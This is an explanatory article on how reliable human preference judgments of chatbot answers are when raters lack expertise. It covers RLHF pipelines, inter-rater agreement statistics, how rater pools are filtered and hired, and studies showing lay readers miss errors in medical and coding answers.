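# How reliable are human preference judgments of AI outputs beyond the raters' expertise?

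## What do raters judge, and when does it exceed their expertise?

Companies train and test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly using human choices. A rater, also called an "annotator" or "labeler" in research papers, reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference judgment. The best-known way to train a model on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

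For many prompts, such as a request for a thank-you letter, any attentive reader can choose the better answer. But people also ask chatbots about medicines, contracts, load-bearing walls and database migrations, where the rater may be unable to tell which answer is correct. A lay rater has no training in the field the answer concerns but may be a specialist in another, so a cardiologist is a lay rater of an answer about bridge design. An expert rater has professional or research training in the field. How far lay judgments of specialist answers deserve trust matters because developers use preference judgments both to train a model and to decide whether it is better than its predecessor.

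### From one choice to a trained model

In an invented example, a patient tells a model that a doctor has prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and asks how to take it. The model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and well organised. It explains how the drug calms the immune system, tells the patient to take 15 mg every morning with food, and adds sound advice on folic acid, alcohol, blood tests and the mouth sores that can signal poisoning. Answer B is two sentences long and tells the patient to take 15 mg once a week, always on the same day, and never daily. Answer B is right, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate weekly, and daily doses taken by mistake have killed people.

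Suppose the rater picks A. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes what happens next in the standard pipeline. If several people rated the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps the adjusted model close to the version that developers had already fine-tuned on hand-picked examples of prompts and responses.

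The scores come from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Say the reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.7. The gap is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.33, or 75%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training runs the calculation backwards. It starts from the choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit them, so if three raters in four prefer A, the scores settle about 1.1 apart with A on top. (A real pair may have only one rater. The reward model then has to generalise from similar pairs.)

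The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and no score marks an answer as acceptable. The data has no such threshold either. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. If both answers had told the patient to take methotrexate daily, the rater would still have chosen one of them.

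Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, also learns from raters' choices but uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

Some of the rater's judgment is lost before training starts. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss, which he describes as common practice. A slight preference for A therefore counts the same as a certain one. The scale also gave raters no way to say they couldn't tell. When raters choose at every turn of a longer conversation, it normally continues from the chosen answer, so the patient's next question would be based on the daily dose.

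### What a lay rater can and cannot assess

The case for preference data rests on the intuition, stated by Lambert, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. His running example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and the intuition seems right for poems. He also says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. The methotrexate question does have a right answer, and the intuition is much weaker there because a person needs the same knowledge to recognise the correct interval between doses as to write it down.

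Just by reading, a lay rater can judge which answer is clearer, has the kinder tone, stays on the question and avoids contradicting itself. These are real qualities, and answer A wins or ties on all of them. Completeness is harder to judge, because a rater can count the topics an answer covers but has to know the subject to notice a missing one. Lay raters therefore report how complete an answer appears, and a long answer with one fatal error does well on that measure.

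To judge the dosing interval, a rater needs either knowledge or outside evidence. A pharmacist knows the correct interval, and a lay rater could find it in the patient leaflet within a few minutes, if they had the time and thought to look. Seeing the two answers side by side helps somewhat, because they contradict each other about the interval, which shows the rater what to check. Raters don't get that hint when both answers contain the same mistake.

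Raters cannot answer some other questions even with the leaflet. The kidneys clear methotrexate from the body, so a weekly dose that suits one patient can poison another whose kidneys work poorly. The prompt contains no test results, so even an expert rater cannot tell whether 15 mg is safe for this patient. The expert's advantage is knowing that someone has to ask for those results.

In some technical fields, developers can avoid this problem. Lambert describes programs that build preference pairs without raters, using a correct solution to a mathematics problem as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Developers can do something similar for code that has a test suite. They therefore depend most on human raters where there is no easy check, which plausibly includes diagnosis, legal advice, structural design and aspects of code that tests rarely cover, such as whether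 another engineer could maintain it.

Even raters who know the limits of their own knowledge have trouble recording them in a single choice. Lambert lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they used. A rater who chooses A because it is friendlier, with no idea whether the dose is right, produces the same label as one who chooses A because they believe the dose. The reward model treats either label as a judgment of the whole answer. Coyne's main recommendation is that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose raters and procedures to suit each one.

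### Quality, judgment and predicted judgment

True quality, the rater's judgment and the reward model's prediction are three different quantities. True quality is how good the answer is for its purpose, which here is telling the patient how to take the drug safely. The rater's judgment is the choice a person makes after reading both answers. The reward model's prediction is an estimate of that choice. In the example, B has the higher true quality, but 75% of raters judge A better, and the reward model predicts a 75% chance that a rater will choose A.

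This reward model's accuracy is the rate at which it predicts raters' choices, so it scores perfectly on this pair. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the developer ultimately cares about how the final language model behaves. More judgments of the same kind, or a larger reward model, can improve predictions of raters' choices, but they don't make those choices more accurate about methotrexate.

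A common simplification in RLHF hides this second gap. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, people who work on the method often assume that each pair has a fixed probability that raters will prefer one answer over the other, and they treat disagreement between raters as noise around it. Even if that assumption is correct, the probability still describes a preference. Lay raters might have a stable 75% preference for the dangerous answer in the methotrexate pair.

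Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated judgments, by the same or different raters, give the same result. Validity is how well a judgment measures what it is used to measure. If a hundred lay raters split 75 to 25 for answer A this week, and nearly all of them repeat their choices next week, the judgments are highly reliable. They may also be a valid measure of which answer such readers like, but they are not a valid measure of which answer gives the correct dose, and repeating them cannot reveal this problem. Validity does require some reliability, since a rater who picks at random cannot be tracking correctness. Agreement between raters, which developers often use to check their labels, is evidence about reliability.

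Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should first ask whether raters' responses are preferences at all, and only then how to combine them. Behavioural scientists have long known that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from contextual cues. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two RLHF datasets. When they removed raters with highly inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise would mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters' answers were systematically skewed.

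That result concerns harm and values, so it applies to specialist facts only by analogy, and a majority that flips isn't necessarily right. Still, the analogy seems fair. A rater who must choose between "every morning" and "once a week" will pick one even with no view on the matter, and the cues available for making that choice are tone and length.

Validity also depends on what the developer wants the judgment for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply evidence about some fact, or about what a community believes. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public with standing to decide how a system should behave. Lay raters can fill the last role well, and for a question such as how blunt a chatbot should be, a random sample of the public may be the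 right panel. But whether methotrexate is safe to take daily is a factual question that a vote can't settle. Raters can only contribute evidence on it, and Coyne observes that evidence on factual matters typically requires credentials of some kind (first-hand knowledge, testimony or expertise).

### Who the raters are

Early RLHF projects did not select raters for such credentials. Coyne compares two influential papers from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft threshold. Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, without filtering on agreement, and hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Neither method tests whether a person knows pharmacology. OpenAI's method is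 particularly weak on specialist prompts because it treats the researchers' answers as correct, and AI researchers are usually lay raters themselves on a topic like methotrexate.

*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) recounts WIRED's reporting that Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023, many of them writers and teachers. In December 2024, however, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for reviewers at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors evaluate Gemini's answers. Reviewers could previously skip prompts far outside their expertise, but Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays the allegation that Google told GlobalLogic to end this. Android Authority quotes the new instruction to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and says reviewers were to add a note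 about the missing knowledge.

In the methotrexate case, the parts a lay reviewer understands are exactly the parts on which answer A wins. The note would help only if someone later discarded or discounted the rating, because the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for it. (The reports describe reviews of answer quality. Whether those reviews ever trained a reward model is not public.)

By 2026 the demand for specialists was large. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor works with tens of thousands of experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $120 an hour for software engineers and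 $170 for experts in condensed matter physics. It also reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

These figures show a real shift in hiring, but they are weak evidence about preference data. The 30% is a share of people rather than judgments, and an expert on the platform may well rate answers outside their own field. Much of the new expert work also doesn't involve choosing between two outputs. Chiao and her colleagues produce rubric ratings, scoring one output at a time against criteria that experts in the field wrote together. Generalists also remain in demand. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes a $50-an-hour role reviewing AI search output for errors. The advertised requirements include clear writing, sound reasoning and a "quality-obsessed mindset".

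Ordinary users also act as raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two completions and asks for a choice, and other products collect a thumbs up or down. Lambert writes that, depending on the application, this feedback may train later models or only help compare existing ones. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine usually do so because they don't know the answer, so the users who rate answers to specialist questions are mostly laypeople. AI systems now also supply some of the preference data, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

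Outsiders can check very little of this. CBS News reports that job postings typically omit the developer's name and that workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Nobody outside Google knows how many contractors it uses for AI work, though The Nation (2025) cites an estimate of as many as 12,000 across seven to ten firms. Lambert finds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. OpenAI published its complete instructions for InstructGPT raters but later deleted them.

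*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic survey of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, including data and labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points. IBM earned all 34, so secrecy on this scale is not technically necessary. Three of the indicators cover data that people produce for training: its main sources, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. None of the three, as defined, covers workers' qualifications, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing whether the people who judged its medical answers had any medical training.

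## What does agreement between raters show?

Companies disclose little about who their raters are, but several public datasets come with figures for how often raters agree. Whether agreement is evidence that raters choose correctly, as well as reliably, depends on how researchers calculate it and whether raters tend to make the same mistakes.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when neither rater pays attention. Suppose two raters sort answers into "safe" and "unsafe", and each says "safe" 95% of the time at random, without regard to content. Both say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

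Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, which Cohen's method calculates from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, P_o and P_e are both 90.5%, so kappa is 0.

Randolph's kappa uses the same formula but sets P_e to one divided by the number of labels, which assumes that raters choosing at random would pick each label equally often. With two labels, P_e is 50%, so the inattentive raters score (0.905 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.81.

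Cohen's kappa can also mislead when one label is rare. Suppose one answer in twenty is unsafe and each rater labels 95% of answers correctly, with independent mistakes. These competent raters also agree on 90.5% of answers, and their Randolph's kappa is again 0.81. But their Cohen's kappa is only 0.45, because unsafe answers are so rare that half of each rater's "unsafe" labels are wrong. Randolph's kappa is therefore the same for the competent and inattentive pairs, while Cohen's makes the competent pair look mediocre. When labels are this unbalanced, researchers would do better to publish how often the raters gave each combination of labels.

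Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Three physicians rated each of 140 answers on 12 criteria, such as whether the answer showed signs of incorrect reasoning. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, was above 0.8 on ten criteria and above 0.6 on the other two. The team explains in the appendix that it chose this statistic because some labels were rare.

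Physicians gave Med-PaLM 2's answers the best rating 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the criterion. If each criterion were a yes-or-no question and physicians gave favourable labels at those rates without reading the answers, Randolph's kappa would still exceed 0.8 on seven of the twelve criteria. On three others it would be only 0.70 to 0.75, so the reported values above 0.8 show that physicians agreed there partly because of what the answers said. Physicians agreed least about missing content and unnecessary content, the two criteria on which they found fault most often. Most of the high agreement could therefore come from physicians finding few faults, so it is weak evidence that they would identify the same answers as faulty.

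These figures also apply only to rubric ratings. Med-PaLM 2's best-known result came from preference judgments on 1,066 consumer questions, in which physicians favoured its answers over other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria. Singhal and colleagues suggest that side-by-side comparison intuitively reduces variation between raters, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not assess it for these judgments.

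### Scales, larger groups and scores

Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer, so their disagreements vary in size. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. In its quadratic form, the penalty is proportional to the square of the distance between two ratings, so a four-step gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-step gap.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with unordered labels, ordered scales or numerical scores:

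α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect after shuffling all the ratings among the items. Alpha suits large preference datasets, in which a different handful of people rates each pair. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead chose weighted Cohen's kappa for a dataset with about 1,000 raters because groups of raters seldom had many items in common. That isn't a strong reason to avoid alpha, which tolerates missing ratings.

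For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variation in scores into differences between items, differences between lenient and harsh raters, and leftover error:

ICC = σ²_items/(σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_error)

Another version leaves out σ²_raters, so it isn't lowered by a rater who always scores ten points below everyone else. This version is suitable for ranking answers but not for deciding whether an answer passes a fixed mark. An ICC can describe either a single rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. If the single-rater ICC is 0.5, the average of four comparable raters has an ICC of 0.8, though the individual raters are no more reliable. In every version, σ²_items depends on how the raters see the items, so if they all overvalue long answers, the ICC counts the resulting score differences as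 real differences between items.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement does reveal accuracy. Suppose every pair has one correct choice, and two raters each make it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, with probability p², and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)², since there is only one wrong choice to make. Their agreement is

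a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

If the raters agree on 73% of pairs, 2p − 1 is √0.46, or about 0.68, so each rater's accuracy, p, is about 84%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by either rater usually produces a disagreement.

The equation has a second solution, 16%, because two raters who are each right 16% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. Choosing the higher solution assumes that raters do better than a coin toss, which is plausible when they judge thank-you letters but less safe when they judge drug doses. The equation also assumes that both raters are equally accurate. If one is right 95% of the time, 73% agreement implies that the other is right only 76% of the time.

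Independence is the assumption least likely to hold, because some pairs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose all raters know the answer to the same 46% of pairs and each tosses a coin for the other 54%. Any two raters then agree on all of the first group and about half of the second, which again makes 73%. Each rater is also right on about 73% of pairs, rather than the 84% that the same agreement would imply if their errors were independent.

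Misleading cues do more damage. Imagine that raters are right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs, but in 30% of pairs the wrong answer is friendlier and more detailed, and only one rater in ten resists it. Two raters agree on 82% of pairs of either kind, from which the formula infers an accuracy of 90%. Their real accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. (Shared errors of this kind also survive a majority vote.)

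For two raters from the same pool, uneven difficulty can only make the formula overestimate accuracy, so 73% agreement implies an accuracy of at most 84%. If 75% of lay raters choose the wrong answer on a single pair, the one with the daily methotrexate dose, two of them agree 62.5% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 75%, but their true accuracy is 25%.

### Agreement in preference datasets

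The 75% agreement threshold OpenAI set for applicants to rate InstructGPT outputs would correspond to about 85% accuracy if the applicants and OpenAI's researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. But on medical questions, the two groups probably shared many mistakes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 participants in a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data.

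More recent public datasets contain several judgments of each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. NVIDIA used generalists for HelpSteer2 and removed prompts containing code because these raters lacked the expertise. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct choices between the same answers. For HelpSteer3, raters of science and mathematics answers had to hold a relevant degree, and raters of code had to have worked in software engineering (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had discarded. All the figures below are quadratic-weighted kappas.

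| Data | Raters | Filtering | Kappa | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and graduate-degree holders | None | 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from scores | Generalists | None | 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's 2022 pairs, relabelled | Computer science course participants | None | 0.43 | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Generalists | None | 0.49 | Wang and colleagues |
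| Anthropic's 2022 pairs, relabelled | Computer science course participants | Widest disagreements removed | 0.72 | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Generalists | Outliers, wide disagreements and near-ties removed | 0.88 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3, general | Generalists | Outliers and wide disagreements removed | 0.90 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | Holders of relevant degrees | Outliers and wide disagreements removed | 0.89 | Wang and colleagues |
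| HelpSteer3, code | People with software engineering experience | Outliers and wide disagreements removed | 0.90 | Wang and colleagues |

Filtering separates the high values from the low ones much more clearly than expertise does. For HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3, three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three most similar scores and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This procedure would raise agreement among people who were guessing. If five raters toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar votes turns chance agreement into perfect agreement. (NVIDIA's scale has more points and many pairs had fewer raters, so the real effect is smaller.)

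The procedure can also discard the only informed score. Suppose five people score the methotrexate pair. Three lay raters give −2, one gives −1, and a pharmacist gives +3 for the weekly dose. The team would keep the three scores of −2 and record unanimous support for the daily dose.

There is a reasonable case for some filtering, since some raters are careless. Wang and colleagues found in early work on HelpSteer2 that agreement between raters was crucial for training. They and their vendor clarified the instructions, reviewed the ratings and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, eventually excluding about half of all ratings. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Their reward model trained on the resulting dataset scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a designated better answer, compared with 73.9% for one trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. But the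 two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so higher agreement may explain only part of the gap.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 raters is during training. It finds that most are reliable, and it gives less weight to the judgments of a sizeable minority. These estimates come from the preference data itself, with no outside answer key, so a specialist who keeps contradicting a mistaken majority could also be given less weight.

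A fairer check compares a label with the judgment of someone who had no part in producing it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets up this check for HelpSteer3. It holds back one rater's judgment and, where the remaining raters all favoured the same answer, compares that judgment with theirs. Comparing each label with the judgments used to produce it gives 100% agreement at every strength of preference, and the paper rightly excludes that result from its conclusion.

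### What raters disagree about

Raters can disagree for reasons other than carelessness or ignorance. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed substantially over which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of these pairs, they judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

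This result is good evidence that tastes differ, but it cannot show how often raters miss errors, because the samples contained only pairs on which raters disagreed. If every rater approves the same false statement, the pair never enters the sample.

Experts also disagree about general requests. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026), an independent researcher, found that the two experts rating a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Most of these prompts are open-ended requests from real users, so the figure is weak evidence of how often physicians would disagree about medical answers. Jha then compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs were probably easier than average. Across the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners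 ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha resolved splits within a group.

Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in MultiPref identically, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order of at least two models on a ten-model leaderboard, assuming evenly spaced models and shifts of the same size. Even if the ranking stayed the same, the differences could still affect training, because a reward model learns from individual pairs. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences but did not test this. The choice of group also affects how often AI judges appear to agree with humans. All three AI judges in the study agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

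The meaning of "expert" needs checking in such comparisons. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups on 209 pairs covering general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. When the researchers counted only verdicts that named a winner, the groups agreed 77% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 6.5% of the time.

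The main text calls one group domain experts, but the appendix describes them as highly educated employees who had several rounds of annotation training. The other group came from the general public. The comparison therefore shows that people with and without annotation training rarely reach opposite verdicts. It doesn't show that members of the public match specialists, and without gold labels (answers the researchers treat as correct), it can't show which group was right.

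How the question is asked also changes raters' answers, but it made little difference to how much they agreed with each other in a study by Dsouza and Kovatchev. Each rater judged the same material twice, once by scoring the answers separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement, was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices when the strength of each preference was included. This is evidence against the common view that choices are more reliable than scores, although the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have lowered both figures.

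Individual raters were not very consistent between scoring answers and choosing between them directly. Their scores and choices agreed in only 60% of cases, counting ties as a separate outcome, and reversed in about 12%. The sets of most disputed items in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Very few items were therefore ambiguous in both formats, and much of the disagreement came from the task.

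### Answers without a preference behind them

One explanation for this instability is that some raters have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same policy questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed survey results.

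HelpSteer2-Preference let raters skip a task or mark both answers as invalid but, like Anthropic's early scale, did not let them declare a tie. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. But without a tie option, raters who have no preference also have to choose.

Ghafouri and colleagues call a response with no preference behind it a "non-attitude". They distinguish it from a genuine preference, a preference the rater constructs on the spot, and a response that comes from misunderstanding the task. To tell these apart, they propose repeating items, rewording them, changing their order and comparing answers to related questions. A stable preference should stay the same through all of these changes.

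The researchers tried the first test on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. In 136 of 683 comparisons of near-identical items scored by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 of the 44, or 57%, as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

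The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the subject. The researchers count unstable scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they assume nobody has a real view about one, but they usually count unstable scores for a controversial reply as constructed preferences. This helps explain why they classified all the inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes.

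The researchers tested the effect of rewording with PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. When a rater scored two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. There were only three equivalent pairs, so the 16.7% figure may depend heavily on their particular wordings.

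Neither test involved choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a choice can be a more direct task, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Most widely used RLHF datasets can't show how often this is true, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

Consistency tests would detect a lay rater who guesses at the methotrexate dose, since the guesses would change from one occasion to the next, but not one who always picks the longer answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people who consistently interpret "helpful" as, say, emotionally supportive. To find out whether raters can recognise a correct answer, researchers must already know which answer in each pair is correct.

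## Can lay raters tell whether a specialist answer is right?

Current evidence suggests that lay raters mostly can't tell whether a specialist answer is right, though few studies have tested this directly. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested it in medicine in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer them. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They drew 30 answers from each class and added 30 that doctors had written on HealthTap.

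In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten questions and one answer to each question, without knowing who had written the answers. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales.

| Lay participants' judgment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Found it trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
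| Found it complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood it | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

The two AI columns are more useful than the doctors' scores for testing whether lay readers notice errors. Participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. Given equal numbers of each, they would sort (95% + 13%)/2, or 54%, of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance. They rated the high-accuracy answers slightly higher on every scale in the table, so their ratings contained a little information about accuracy.

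The doctors' low scores don't show that participants were wrong about them. HealthTap's doctors typed quick replies, some with misspellings and run-together sentences, which participants found harder to understand. Six other physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

That blind check also casts doubt on the labels "high-accuracy" and "low-accuracy". The physicians who assigned them knew that an AI had written the answers, and Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew this rated AI answers lower. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" also counted as low-accuracy. Some of the accepted answers were therefore probably fine, so the 87% can't be read as a rate of false approval (a rater's acceptance of an output that is wrong or unsafe).

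The study differs from today's preference rating in other ways too. GPT-3 is an old model, and its answers averaged 40 to 44 words, far shorter than a typical chatbot answer today. Participants also saw one answer at a time, so they couldn't use a contradiction between two answers as a hint that at least one was wrong.

### When raters can look things up

Shekar's participants only read the answers, but programmers can also run code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to compare answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Participants had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and completed about five on average. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look for the same question on Stack Overflow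 or ask ChatGPT. All 12 tested at least part of one answer.

The programmers failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% would have been wrong if they had chosen among its answers without regard to correctness. The programmers also had some sense of which source was better, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21.

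These participants were not fully lay raters. Eleven were students and one was a software engineer, and eight of the 12 called themselves proficient programmers. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error, although six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. A study of 12 people could easily fail to detect such a link, so it is better evidence that people with general training miss errors than that specialist training makes no difference.

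The percentages are also out of date. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of 517 GPT-3.5 answers, and some of the errors were crude, such as a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind. Their remaining errors may be harder to spot, but a study of GPT-3.5 can't show whether they are.

GPQA, a science test that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, gives a cleaner measure of how much searching helps. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, while people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect. The non-experts spent over 30 minutes on a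 question on average and could search the web freely.

Guessing alone gives 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, a score of 34% means that the non-experts knew 12% of the answers, and 65% means that the experts knew 53%. On the same assumption, if both groups had to choose between the correct answer and a single wrong one, the non-experts would be right 56% of the time and the experts 77%. (Real people can often rule out an option or two, so this is only a rough conversion.)

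People using a search engine still have to know which facts apply and how to reason from them. A leaflet is enough to check how often to take methotrexate, but judging whether the dose suits a patient with poor kidneys and three other prescriptions is closer to answering a GPQA question. However, GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer by searching, so the scores can't show how often searching would fail on the specialist questions people ask chatbots. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, is even less suitable for estimating this, because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which guarantees a gap between the two groups.

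Expertise also comes in degrees. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts rated AI-written reports. Where an AI judge disagreed with a rating, researchers showed the expert the AI's reasons and let them keep their rating or switch. Experts switched more often when the topic was only close to their specialty than when it was within it. The comparison used only ten questions of each kind, and switching may sometimes have been right, but the result suggests that specialists in a neighbouring field are more easily swayed by a fluent argument.

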